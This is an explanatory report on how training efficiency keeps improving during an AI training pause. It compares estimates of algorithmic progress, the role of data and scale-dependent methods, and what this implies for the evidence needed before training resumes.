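# Algorithmic progress during an AI training pause and the bar for resuming

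## What a training pause stops and what it leaves running

An AI training pause is a period in which developers may not run some or all of the large computations that produce new AI models. Proposals range from a delay of a few weeks at one company to a treaty lasting decades, and most are for a temporary pause. Research into how to train models can continue during a pause unless it is also restricted, so methods and data can keep improving. The first large training run after the pause may therefore produce a more capable model than the last one before it, even on the same hardware. Whoever decides when training may resume has to judge whether that model calls for stronger evidence of safety, and whether the requirement will keep rising as the pause continues.

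Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace of development in September 2026. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that both Anthropic and OpenAI have delayed training over safety concerns. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a slowdown but calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

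### How developers make a model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes the few stages that use most of the computing. In pre-training, developers feed a neural network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio, and an automatic procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, until the network predicts such material well. This takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but isn't specialised for any particular task.

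Post-training makes the base model useful. Developers train it further on chosen examples or with reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Inference means running the finished model, for example to plan a trip. It also takes compute, and reasoning systems use much more because they write out intermediate steps before they answer.

A pause on "training" could cover all of these stages or only some. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports that capability gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing at the time of use, and less from larger pre-training runs. If a rule stopped only pre-training, developers could still improve every existing base model and build better scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it use tools and pursue a task over many steps.

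*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists three primary drivers of AI progress: compute, data and algorithms. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Algorithms here include the design of the network, the procedure that adjusts its weights and the method for dividing a compute budget between model size and data. Developers improve data by filtering out low-quality material and duplicates, or by generating artificial examples that teach a model more than data scraped from the internet. A ban on large training runs limits the compute in any one run but does not directly restrict algorithms or data.

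### Effective compute

Algorithmic progress, sometimes called software progress, is improvement in training methods and data that lets a model reach the same capability with less training compute. Researchers use effective compute to measure it on the same scale as hardware. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained since some reference date.

Suppose a cluster of chips can supply 10²⁵ FLOP for one training run, and researchers find a method that needs half as many operations to reach any given capability. If last year's model took the full 10²⁵ FLOP, the cluster can now match it with 5 × 10²⁴. A full run now produces a model that would have taken 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP under the old method, so effective compute has doubled without any new chips.

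Gains in compute and algorithmic efficiency multiply, so they are easier to count in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. A doubling adds about 0.3 of an order of magnitude. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) contains an early calculation of this kind. The largest experiments used 300,000 times more compute in 2018 than in 2012, and methods had become about 25 times more efficient, so effective compute rose 7.5-million-fold, or nearly seven orders of magnitude. The factor of 25 comes from a single image-recognition network, ShuffleNet, so the total is reliable only if efficiency on other tasks improved at a similar rate.

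For a pause, the useful quantity is the ratio between two runs:

effective compute of first run after ÷ effective compute of last run before = (growth in training compute) × (growth in efficiency)

The algorithmic overhang consists of efficiency gains that accumulate while large training runs are paused and that developers can use as soon as runs resume. The hardware overhang consists of the additional or better chips available by then. If efficiency doubles during a pause and the number of chips available for one run triples, the first large run allowed afterward has six times the effective compute of the last one before the pause.

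A single efficiency number hides the fact that the gain from a method can depend on the size of the training run. In 2022 a new rule for splitting a compute budget between model size and data, known as Chinchilla, replaced an older rule that favoured bigger models and less data. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated, for each budget, how much compute was needed under the new rule to match the lowest prediction error possible under the old one. The saving was 1.75-fold for models the size of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, and 4-fold for models the size of Google's much larger PaLM. These figures come from fitted formulas rather than side-by-side training runs. The comparison is still fair, because PaLM and GPT-3 had used proportions of data to model size close to those of the old rule.

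Chinchilla is thus a scale-dependent innovation, a method whose efficiency gain grows with the size of the run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives the general definition. For an old method A and a new method A′, let f(C) be the number such that A′ with compute C/f(C) matches A with compute C. If f(C) is 2 everywhere, the new method halves the compute needed at every size. If f(C) rises with C, a test on a small run understates the method's gain on a large one. As the largest runs keep growing, such a method can also look like new progress year after year, only because developers are applying it at sizes where its gain is larger.

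The other complication is that algorithmic progress takes two forms. Catch-up progress reduces the compute needed to match a capability that some model has already reached, while frontier progress raises the best capability attainable with a given compute budget. Distillation, in which developers train a small student model on the outputs of a stronger teacher, can produce the first without the second. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes it as a cheap way to spread capabilities, but adds that it cannot directly advance the state of the art because it needs a teacher that already exists. A year of rapid distillation would make the best existing model much cheaper to reproduce, but might not improve what the first permitted training run could achieve.

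### Four kinds of pause

People who write about pausing AI often mean quite different measures. The mildest is a compute cap, a legal or agreed upper limit on training compute. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes one, a "Compute Pause Button" that would block any training run above a critical size anywhere in the world. Everything below the cap continues, including the training of new models with better methods. For this reason, Finke (2026) writes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that a cap "will not pause AI development" even if it is set below the size of run in common use.

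The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If training became four times as efficient, a developer could therefore train a model as good as R1 without exceeding the limit. Scher and colleagues accept this, and they expect models trained at their threshold to be more capable, perhaps much more, by the time such an agreement takes effect.

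A stricter pause halts all frontier training, so no developer may train a model that would match or pass the best existing ones, whatever the size of the run. Researchers can still run small experiments and prepare data, and companies can still sell access to existing models, which may help with the research. OpenAI partially paused in this way in August 2026. It stopped reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned run for longer, while smaller training runs and evaluations continued, as Liu Xiaojie (2026) reported in Yicai (*“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*). The stated purpose of the smaller runs was to observe how models behave and to check safeguards, but such runs can also teach a developer which training methods work.

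Under a cap, developers use much of their new efficiency as it arrives, in training runs just below the limit. Under a halt, the gains accumulate until training resumes. The same research could therefore lead to a series of modest steps under a cap or a single large one after a halt.

The draft by Scher and colleagues goes further than either by also banning research that advances general AI capabilities. They reason that if an agreement limits only compute or only algorithms, capability will improve through the other. In *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) also wants a pause on AI research and development as a whole. Such a ban shrinks the algorithmic overhang but doesn't remove it, because some relevant work will be lawful and some will go undetected.

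These measures don't stop chip production. Scher and colleagues would track new AI chips and keep large concentrations of them in monitored facilities, but the world's stock would still grow during their halt. The strictest kind of pause also freezes chip production. Scher and colleagues discuss an even harsher option, in which states would decommission existing chips and the supply chain, so a country that broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against it to preserve the safe use of existing models.

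| Kind of pause | What goes on | Algorithmic overhang | Hardware overhang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on the largest runs | Training below the cap, all research, chip production | Yes, though developers use part of it below the cap | Yes |
| Halt to all frontier training | Small experiments, all research, chip production | Yes | Yes |
| Halt plus a ban on capability research | Permitted research, use of existing models, chip production | Small: permitted and hidden work only | Yes |
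| Halt, research ban and freeze on chip production | Permitted research, use of existing models on existing chips | Small: permitted and hidden work only | None from new chips, though developers could pool old ones |

The company heads have something looser in mind than any row of the table. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) states that pacing means companies take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators confirm it. He states that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Overhang can still arise under pacing if a company postpones a run while its researchers keep working.

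### The argument that the bar rises

Assurance is the evidence and argument that a model is safe enough to train or use. The resumption bar is the level of assurance a developer must reach before going ahead with a specified run. Finke calls rules for raising a compute cap "relaxation conditions", and notes that writers on AI agreements have given these rules little attention because they naturally began with the restrictions.

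The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Efficiency accumulates during a pause, because researchers go on finding methods and data that lower the compute needed for a given capability.
2. The first permitted run uses that efficiency, so it produces a more capable model than the last run before the halt.
3. A more capable model needs stronger assurance.
4. Therefore the resumption bar rises with the length of the pause.

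The comparison is between a training run before the halt and one after it. Without a pause, developers would have used the same gains as soon as they found them. So the argument, even if sound, shows only that a safety case good enough for the run that the halt prevented may be too weak for the first run after it. It does not show that pausing makes AI more dangerous than never pausing would.

The parts headed "How fast training becomes more efficient" and "How much algorithmic progress would continue during a pause" test premise 1. Past rates of progress were measured while the largest runs kept growing, and researchers need compute to test ideas, so a halt could slow them down. Automation, however, could speed up their work. Amodei writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI increasingly helps to build its successors, and most kinds of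 pause would leave those systems running.

Premise 2 depends on frontier progress, and on methods that researchers have tried only on small runs still working at full size. "How capable the first permitted run would be" discusses this.

Companies already act as though premise 3 were true. In August 2026 OpenAI announced stronger safeguards after early signs that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattack capability in its safety framework (OpenAI, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*). Amodei wants governments to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). But a model could be somewhat more capable than the last one without crossing a new threshold,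 and so need no new kind of evidence. The section "Whether a more capable first run needs stronger assurance" examines how far the premise holds.

A rising bar is a serious obstacle only if safety research advances more slowly than the bar rises, a question covered in "Whether safety research can catch up with the rising bar". "Restricting research so that less progress accumulates" covers measures against premise 1, and "Setting the conditions and the size of the first runs" covers measures against premise 2. One such measure is to use less training compute in the first run to offset efficiency gains. If efficiency has doubled, a first run with half the training compute of the last run before the halt has the same effective compute. "What the evidence supports" assesses the argument as a whole.

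## How fast training becomes more efficient

Estimates of algorithmic progress run from less than 2× to about 60× a year. A rate of 3× means the compute needed to reach a given capability falls to a third in a year. If efficiency kept improving at the same rate through a one-year halt, the first permitted run would have less than twice the effective compute of the last run before the halt at the low end, and about 60 times at the high end, assuming both used the same physical compute. The estimates differ in large part because researchers have measured different things over different periods, and some of those things don't affect the first run after a halt.

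Researchers cannot observe algorithmic progress directly, so they usually estimate it as the growth in capability that training compute does not explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to the way economists estimate productivity, as the part of growth that labour and capital do not explain. Estimates of algorithmic progress therefore include the effect of anything else that makes models better, such as better data.

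### Tracking the cheapest models

One way to estimate the rate is to pick a level of capability, such as a score on a benchmark (a standard set of test questions), and list every model that has reached it. Researchers keep only the models that needed less training compute than all earlier ones at that level, plot their compute on a logarithmic scale against their release dates, and fit a straight line, whose slope is the estimated rate of progress.

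Suppose the first model to reach some score took 10²⁵ FLOP to train in January, another reached it in July with 3 × 10²⁴, and a third reached it the next January with 10²⁴. The compute needed to reach that score fell by a factor of 10 over the year, so training became 10× more efficient.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit behind the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, applied this method to models from 2023 to 2025 in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). The analysis combines capability scores from the company Artificial Analysis with training compute estimates from Epoch AI, a research organisation. It estimates a separate rate for each capability level, and the median is 16× a year. A weighted average, using weights the author chose by judgement, is 1.76 orders of magnitude a year, or about 60×, which means the compute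 needed halves every two months. MIRI forecast a lower rate of 20× for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) tried much the same method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* to check their main result, but considered the method quite unreliable. They sorted models into overlapping capability bands of 6 to 12 models each. The compute needed fell 300× a year in the band from 1.3 to 1.6 on their scale, but only 10× a year in the band from 1.4 to 1.7. Across all ten bands, the rate ranged from 2× to 400× a year, with a median of about 10×.

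With so few models, a single release can greatly change the trend line. Ho and colleagues point out that GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating from those two models alone would imply that efficiency improves about 244 million-fold (5¹²) a year.

### Fitting a statistical model

The alternative is to fit one equation to many models at once, including those that set no record. *Algorithmic progress in language models* starts from a standard formula for how a model's error falls with size and data:

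L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

Here L is the model's error at predicting text, N is its number of weights, D is the amount of training text, and E is the error that would remain however large N and D became. The other letters are constants. To account for progress, the paper multiplies N and D by factors that grow exponentially with the release date, so that a newer model performs like an older one with more weights and more training text. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the growth rate of efficiency is the sum of the two factors' growth rates.

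The researchers fitted this to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed to reach a given error halved every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months). That is an efficiency gain of 2.7× a year (1.8× to 6.3×), which later writers usually round to 3×. The figure covers pre-training only.

Ho and colleagues use a simpler equation on newer models. They first combined 1,324 results from 38 benchmarks into one capability score for each of 179 models. GPT-4 scores 1.60 on this scale and GPT-5 scores 2.65. They then assumed that

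C = k × ln(F) + b

where C is the capability score, F is training compute, k is the benefit of extra compute, and b is the quality of a model's methods and data. The calculation has three steps:

1. Estimate k from families of models that share the same methods and data but differ in compute. Three generations of Meta's Llama models give an average k of 0.168. A tenfold increase in compute therefore raises the score by 0.168 × ln(10), or 0.39.
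2. Use k to work out b for every model, and see how b changes over time. Among models that were the most capable at their release, b rose by 0.297 a year.
3. Convert that gain into compute. A year of better methods adds 0.297 to the score, and a tenfold increase in compute adds 0.39. The year is therefore worth 0.297 ÷ 0.39, or about 0.77 of an order of magnitude, which is a factor of 6.

The estimated rate depends heavily on k. Estimating k from the original Llama family alone gives 5× a year, while Llama 2 gives 4× and Llama 3.1 gives 20×. Including the statistical error in each estimate, the range is 1× to 50×. Ho and colleagues also estimated k from all models with known compute, instead of from families, and got 2.7× to 3.5×. This probably understates progress, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so some of the benefit of the methods is counted as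 a benefit of compute. When they fitted compute and release date in one regression, they got 20×.

### Estimates from autumn 2026

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), published in late October, gives the most recent estimate. It is 0.92 log points a year, or about 2.5×, with a range from 1.5× to 7.5×. This is a weighted average of four older estimates and includes no new measurement of training efficiency. It is also an estimate of something slightly different, which is how quickly a fixed stock of chips can do more AI research. Half the weight therefore goes to the fall in the cost of running models, which appears to be about 3.2× a year for open-weight models after allowing for cheaper hardware. The other half is split equally between pre-training from 2012 to 2023, image recognition, and the small part of language-model progress that does not depend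 on the size of the run.

Tadepalli separately cites an estimate by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker that training efficiency grows 3.6× a year (1.27 log points), with a 95% interval from about 2× to 37×. They measured capability by the length of the tasks that models can complete.

| Estimate | Models | Central yearly gain | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 2012–2023, pre-training only | 2.7× | 1.8× to 6.3× |
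| Ho and colleagues, statistical model | 2023–2025 | 6× | 1× to 50× |
| Ho and colleagues, cheapest models | 2023–2025 | 10× (median) | 2× to 400× across capability bands |
| MIRI, cheapest models | 2023–2025 | 16× (median), 60× (weighted) | 2× to 200× (forecast for the next year) |
| Tadepalli, pooled | Mostly 2012–2023 | 2.5× | 1.5× to 7.5× |

None of these estimates uses models from 2026, when, according to Amodei, AI began to advance drastically faster.

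### Why the estimates disagree

The 3× figure is lower than the others partly because it leaves out post-training, which has since become a main source of gains. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites an estimate that the move from conventional to reasoning models was worth as much as 10× more pre-training compute, although reasoning models also cost much more to run. A method that includes post-training and covers 2023 to 2025 captures that jump. Extrapolating from its result would be risky, since a pause might or might not contain another advance of that size.

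Progress may also have sped up. Ho and colleagues found that the best capability score rose by 0.35 a year before April 2024 and by 0.69 a year afterwards. Growth in compute contributed to both increases, so efficiency gains did not necessarily double, but the rate for 2012 to 2023 may be out of date.

Outsiders also often have to estimate training compute, and an error in the estimate for one model can change the result a lot. In the example of three models above, if the last one had used 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP instead of 10²⁴, the yearly gain between the first and the last would be about 3× instead of 10×. Published figures for the final training run leave out compute used to generate artificial data, so a model can appear to have needed much less compute than it did.

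Distillation creates a similar problem. A small model that learned from a stronger one looks very efficient if nobody counts the compute used for the teacher. Ho and colleagues removed known distilled models from their main analysis. Putting them back changed the estimate only from 6× to 5×, which suggests that distillation does not drive that result. But this test may miss some distilled models, because companies often don't disclose distillation, and even leading models may have learned partly from others. Distillation can distort methods that track the cheapest models more, because it produces cheap models that match an earlier leader.

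Developers may also tune their models to benchmarks. Ho and colleagues checked for this by comparing models' scores on benchmarks that leading companies report with their scores on benchmarks that those companies do not. Models scored 0.12 higher on the reported ones, which is less than three months of progress at the recent pace, and the difference was not statistically significant. This is mildly reassuring, but the comparison would not detect data that improves results on test-like questions in general, because it would raise scores on both kinds of benchmark.

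In *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, Whitfill (2025) raises a deeper objection to the statistical approach. Developers choose their compute and data after seeing how well their methods work in smaller experiments, and outside researchers cannot see the quality of those methods.

Estimates of algorithmic progress can be biased when the amount of data companies use depends on how good their methods are. If companies with better methods use less data because they need less to release a leading model, models trained on little data will do surprisingly well. A statistical fit will then underestimate how much extra data helps and attribute too much of the improvement to the passage of time, so the estimate of algorithmic progress will be too high. If the companies with the best methods instead use the most data, the estimate will be too low. In simulations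 by Whitfill, a true rate of 45% a year was estimated as 93% in a case of the first kind and 16.5% in a case of the second.

Some evidence suggests that the estimated growth rate is too high. In controlled experiments, the exponent β, which describes how quickly error falls with more data, is about 0.37, but the fit in *Algorithmic progress in language models* gives about 0.04. The estimated growth rate is inversely proportional to β, so the estimate could be nine times too high. If that correction applied to the whole estimate, a yearly tripling would shrink to a yearly gain of about 13%. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, since the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. The original researchers attributed the difference to the size of the models in their dataset.

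Ho and colleagues avoid part of this problem by estimating the benefit of compute within families of models that share the same methods. But their result is based on only three families with four models each.

### How much of the gain comes from data

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) says "algorithmic progress" is probably a bit of a misnomer, because the term also covers better data. This matters for a pause because a rule against research on algorithms might leave companies free to keep improving their data.

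Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues from experience in the field that data accounts for a large part of recent gains. The main example is Qwen3, a 2025 model with nearly the same design and training set-up as Llama 2 from 2023. Qwen3 performs vastly better, which Millidge attributes almost entirely to a larger dataset aimed much more closely at the tasks people test. Millidge offers no measurements, but proposes training old and new designs on old and new data, with the same compute, to see which change helps more.

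Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took one public training recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on combinations of the two, and scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At their largest budget, 10¹⁹ FLOP, switching from 2019 to 2025 data was equivalent to using 12 times as much compute, and switching from the 2019 to the 2025 recipe was equivalent to using 3.7 times as much. Measured in orders of magnitude, data supplied about two-thirds of the gain.

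The combined improvement was 1.57× a year, or about 15× over the six years. Multiplying the separate gains of 12× and 3.7× would give 44×, so the separate figures overstate what the two changes achieve together. The yearly rate is about half the usual figure of 3×. Patel and Han give several reasons for the gap. Their models were small, and some methods help only in larger ones. They did not test better ways of splitting text into units, new data from human experts, or artificial data. They also chose one recipe and one dataset per year, which may not have been the best available.

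Their split between data and methods may not hold for the largest models, because the experiment used about 1/400,000 of the estimated compute behind DeepSeek-R1. Small models can store little information, so they benefit more from carefully filtered data, while a large model can learn from a bigger and messier dataset. Patel and Han also argue that many new methods were valuable mainly because they kept very large training runs from breaking down, a benefit that small experiments cannot show.

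The measured benefit of better data also depends on the test. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* puts the contribution of better datasets at 3× or less, and calls even that figure highly uncertain. The total gain it tries to explain was measured by models' error at predicting text, and better data may help less with that than with answering exam-like questions. Patel and Han used such questions. In their results, the Pile, a varied collection that includes scientific papers, legal opinions and computer code, did worse than a much smaller set of ordinary web pages, probably because the benchmarks resemble ordinary web text.

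Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, splits progress into five parts:

- changes to the core learning method
- changes that let models handle longer texts
- engineering that makes better use of particular hardware
- better data, including distillation
- changes such as reasoning that do not fit on a scale of efficiency

Byrnes estimates that the core method has improved by less than 10× since 2018, or about 30% a year, not counting the Transformer, the network design behind current language models. Engineering for particular hardware can only improve efficiency so far, because a chip cannot do useful work more than 100% of the time.

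As a check, Byrnes compares GPT-2, which cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, with nanochat, a small open project that matched it for $73 seven years later. Byrnes suggests that this roughly 600-fold drop in cost came from cheaper hardware (6×), better learning methods (5×), engineering (2.5×) and data (8×). On that split, the improvements other than hardware cut the cost 100-fold in seven years, or just under 2× a year. The total comes from two actual training runs, but the split is a guess by Byrnes, who admits to having no experience training language models.

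People who do have that experience give higher numbers. Amodei guessed in 2025 that the rate was about 4× a year, though Byrnes suspects this includes some double-counting. When a company buys more chips, its chips may at first spend more time waiting for one another, until engineers restore the old level of use. Someone could count that repair as algorithmic progress and also count all the new chips as growth in compute. Someone estimating what a first permitted run could do might make the same mistake, and can avoid it by counting the operations the cluster can actually perform in training rather than the maximum on the chips' specification sheet.

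The small-model experiments and the nanochat comparison both suggest gains of less than 2× a year, while estimates from leading models suggest several times that. Both sets of estimates could be right, because leading developers have private data, better post-training and larger runs. Someone setting conditions for those developers should therefore give more weight to the estimates from leading models, even though they are noisier.

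### The rate that applies to the first permitted run

Frontier progress is the gain in what a given compute budget can achieve. The capability of the first large run after a halt depends on it, because that run uses as much compute as the rules allow and aims beyond the best existing model. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to match an existing model, and it determines how long a fixed compute cap keeps a given capability out of reach. If a capability now takes ten times the permitted compute, developers could reach it under the cap after about two years if the compute needed falls 3× a year, one year at 10×, or seven months at 60×. *The Closing Window* (2026), which studies how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, cites the same 3× to 60× range when it discusses thresholds.

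In the equation C = k × ln(F) + b, the two kinds of progress are equivalent because better methods raise capability by the same amount at every level of compute. In practice, catch-up can be faster. A developer who wants to match an existing model knows the goal is achievable and can often train on that model's outputs, while a developer at the frontier has no stronger model whose outputs it can train on. The equivalence also fails for methods whose benefits vary with the size of the training run.

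There is little direct evidence on frontier progress. In the main analysis by Ho and colleagues, better methods alone raise capability by about 0.3 a year at fixed compute, with a range from 0.1 to 0.5. The best models improved by 0.55 a year in total, so a little over half of recent progress would have happened without more compute. As a cross-check, they compared former frontier models with later models that used about the same compute. The median gain was 0.4 a year, equivalent to multiplying compute by about 11 each year if k is 0.168. This second estimate is probably too high for a first permitted run, because many of the later models were far smaller than the leading models of their day and could have learned from them.

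For planning, three rates cover most of the evidence:

| Yearly rate | After 6 months | After 1 year | After 2 years | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low, 3× | 1.7× | 3× | 9× | Pre-training from 2012 to 2023 |
| Middle, 10× | 3.2× | 10× | 100× | Models from 2023 to 2025, with post-training |
| High, 60× (catch-up) | 7.7× | 60× | 3,600× | Weighted average of the cheapest models, 2023 to 2025 |

The middle rate is somewhat cautious for a first permitted run, since the best single estimate for leading models is 6×. The high rate describes catching up with existing models, so it suits testing how long a compute cap would last. Using it for the first permitted run would assume that developers can surpass the best existing model as easily as they can imitate it.

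## How much algorithmic progress would continue during a pause

Past rates of algorithmic progress come from years when training runs were growing quickly. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* relies on an estimate that the compute used to train notable models grew about 4.1× a year. Under a pause that left research legal, nobody could test a new method at full scale, but researchers could use the chips meant for large runs for experiments and would still have help from existing AI systems. Progress could therefore be much slower than usual or, conceivably, faster.

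### How much compute new methods have needed

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, asked how much compute researchers had used to develop the methods behind leading models. Barnett, who works at MIRI, went through the technical reports for Meta's Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and the earlier models they build on, and listed 36 pre-training innovations that the developers had used. These include the Transformer, ways of splitting text into units, low-precision arithmetic and techniques for spreading one training run over thousands of chips.

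For each innovation, Barnett estimated the total operations and hardware capacity used in the paper that introduced it. Total operations are the compute used to train every model for the paper, including comparison runs. Hardware capacity is the number of operations per second that the researchers' chips could perform. The Transformer paper, for instance, reports experiments on a single machine with eight Nvidia P100 chips, and Barnett estimates that these experiments took 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in total. One H100, a much newer Nvidia chip, could repeat all of them in about 11 hours at its full rated speed.

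Some innovations need many chips but almost no total compute. A faster way of doing the same arithmetic gives the same model, so researchers don't have to train a full model to test it. They only have to run a few steps on a cluster large enough to show the speed-up. Nine of the 36 innovations used a negligible number of operations, and one of those nine used the equivalent of about 480 H100s.

Barnett then asked how many of the innovations would have been possible under two strict compute caps. One would have limited researchers to 8 H100s at a time, and the other would have limited the total compute for an innovation to the amount OpenAI used to train GPT-2. About half of the innovations would have been possible under each cap. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

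The hardware result is based on only 23 of the 36 innovations, the ones for which Barnett found hardware figures. Of those, 14 fit within 8 H100s. Eight of the nine that don't fit are techniques for training models too large for a few chips, which matter less while nobody is allowed to train such models. But the 13 innovations without hardware figures include several of those that used the most compute. DeepSeek's experiments on multi-head latent attention, a method that reduces the memory a model needs, used 1.56 × 10²³ FLOP. Eight H100s would need more than seven months for that at full rated speed, and about a year and a half at a more realistic 40%.

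New methods have also come to require more compute and hardware to develop. Excluding innovations with negligible operations, the compute used per innovation grew 2.53× a year (95% confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38), and hardware capacity grew 2.14× a year (1.44 to 2.76). Compute per dollar improved only about 1.3× a year, so cheaper chips explain little of this growth. Seven of the eight innovations from 2024 each took more than 1,500 times as much compute as the Transformer. If the trends continue, the median innovation in 2028 will take 10²⁴ FLOP and around 1,000 H100s. A cap that would have allowed half of past innovations would then block most new ones, unless researchers learned to develop them with less compute.

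Most proposed halts, however, are far looser than either of Barnett's caps. The most compute-intensive of the 36 innovations used 3.85 × 10²³ FLOP across all its published experiments, less than half of the 10²⁴ FLOP at which Scher and colleagues would prohibit a single training run. A company that had to stop its frontier runs but kept its clusters could have done the published work on every innovation on the list.

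However, Barnett's totals count only the compute used for published work. They leave out failed experiments, early exploration and the later, often much larger, runs that confirm that a method still works at scale. They also cover only open models and pre-training, so they exclude reinforcement learning and what the leading American companies have found and kept secret. On the other hand, all of this research took place when leading laboratories had plenty of compute. Under a halt, researchers could use less by stopping unpromising experiments sooner and looking for ideas that take little compute to test.

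A more basic limitation is that Barnett counts innovations without weighting them by how much each improved efficiency. Half of the innovations could account for nearly all of the gain or hardly any of it.

### Gains that grow with the size of the run

*Algorithmic progress in language models* implied that pre-training became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, written mostly by MIT researchers, tried to reproduce that total by measuring the gains from individual innovations.

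The team began with ablation experiments, replacing one part of a small modern Transformer at a time with its older counterpart and measuring the compute needed to reach a fixed error. They tested the activation function, the encoding of word positions, the normalisation method, the learning-rate schedule and the optimiser. Most of the newer versions saved less than half of the compute.

The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate results for all the changes, including the move from an older design called the LSTM to the Transformer, predicted a 21.7-fold improvement, but together the changes gave only 7.9×. Published estimates for innovations the team didn't test, such as better data, would bring the total to about 76×. At small scale, the team could therefore account for less than 100× of the supposed 22,000×.

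The team suspected that the rest appears only in larger runs. To test this they trained three families of models, each in a range of sizes from about 1.6 million weights to between 20 and 29 million: modern Transformers, Transformers with 2017-style components, and LSTMs. For each family they fitted a curve to the best results:

L − 1.9 = A × C⁻ᵅ

L is the model's error, C is training compute, 1.9 is the estimated error that no amount of compute would remove, and A is a constant. The exponent α describes how quickly error falls as compute grows. It was 0.093 for modern Transformers, 0.089 for the older Transformers and 0.067 for LSTMs.

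The two Transformer curves are almost parallel, so improvements to the components since 2017 save roughly the same proportion of compute at every size. The LSTM curve is flatter, so the LSTM falls further behind as runs grow. On these fits, the compute saving from using a Transformer instead of an LSTM grows as C to the power 1 − 0.067/0.093, or about C^0.28, so it nearly doubles with each tenfold increase in compute. The saving is about 7× at 10¹⁶ FLOP, and the team extrapolates it to 352× at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical size for notable models in 2023.

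At that size, the Chinchilla rule for balancing model size and data contributes a factor of 3.7, and everything else counted contributes 2.6. Multiplying all the gains together gives about 3,360×, which is much closer to 22,000×. Measured in orders of magnitude, 88% of that 3,360× gain comes from two scale-dependent changes, the Transformer and the Chinchilla rule.

That total is very sensitive to the assumptions behind it. It extrapolates across at least five orders of magnitude of compute from experiments whose largest model had 29 million weights, while the largest Llama 3.1 has 405 billion. When the team made the gap between the Transformer and LSTM exponents 25% smaller or larger, the total ranged from 485× to 35,860× with the result at 10¹⁶ FLOP held fixed, and from 17× to 2.16 million× with the constant A held fixed instead. The LSTMs might also have scaled better with more tuning,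 because researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and very little time learning how to scale LSTMs.

The evidence that the Transformer's advantage grows with size is stronger than the evidence for any particular multiplier. The claim follows from the difference between two measured slopes, and earlier researchers had seen the same pattern in speech models. The two scale-dependent changes still made up most of the gain when the team varied the exponents.

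If the claim is right, some of the progress measured in the past needed no new ideas. A series of ever-larger Transformers built to the same design seems to become about 63% more efficient every year when compared with LSTMs, but doesn't improve when compared with an ordinary Transformer. Over the six years from 2017 to 2023, that rate comes to about 19×, a little over a third of the 3,360× gain when both are measured in orders of magnitude. This part of the progress would stop when training runs stopped growing, and would resume if the first run permitted after the pause were larger than the last one before it.

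### Finding an idea and measuring its gain

The two studies seem to disagree about policy. Barnett expects that compute caps alone would not slow algorithmic progress much, while the MIT team writes that limits on compute may slow it substantially. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) addresses the same question and sorts advances into compute-independent and compute-dependent ones. "Compute-dependent" is its term for scale-dependent methods, which help small models little or even harm them.

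Sanderson and colleagues estimated from published results that the Transformer reduces the compute needed by 20× to 50×, and that mixture-of-experts designs, which use only some of a model's weights for each word, reduce it by 7× to 11×. They classify both as compute-dependent. The compute-independent advances they studied saved less than 2× each. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025), a member of the same team, writes that perhaps 99% of all past gains were compute-dependent and that the largest advances needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate.

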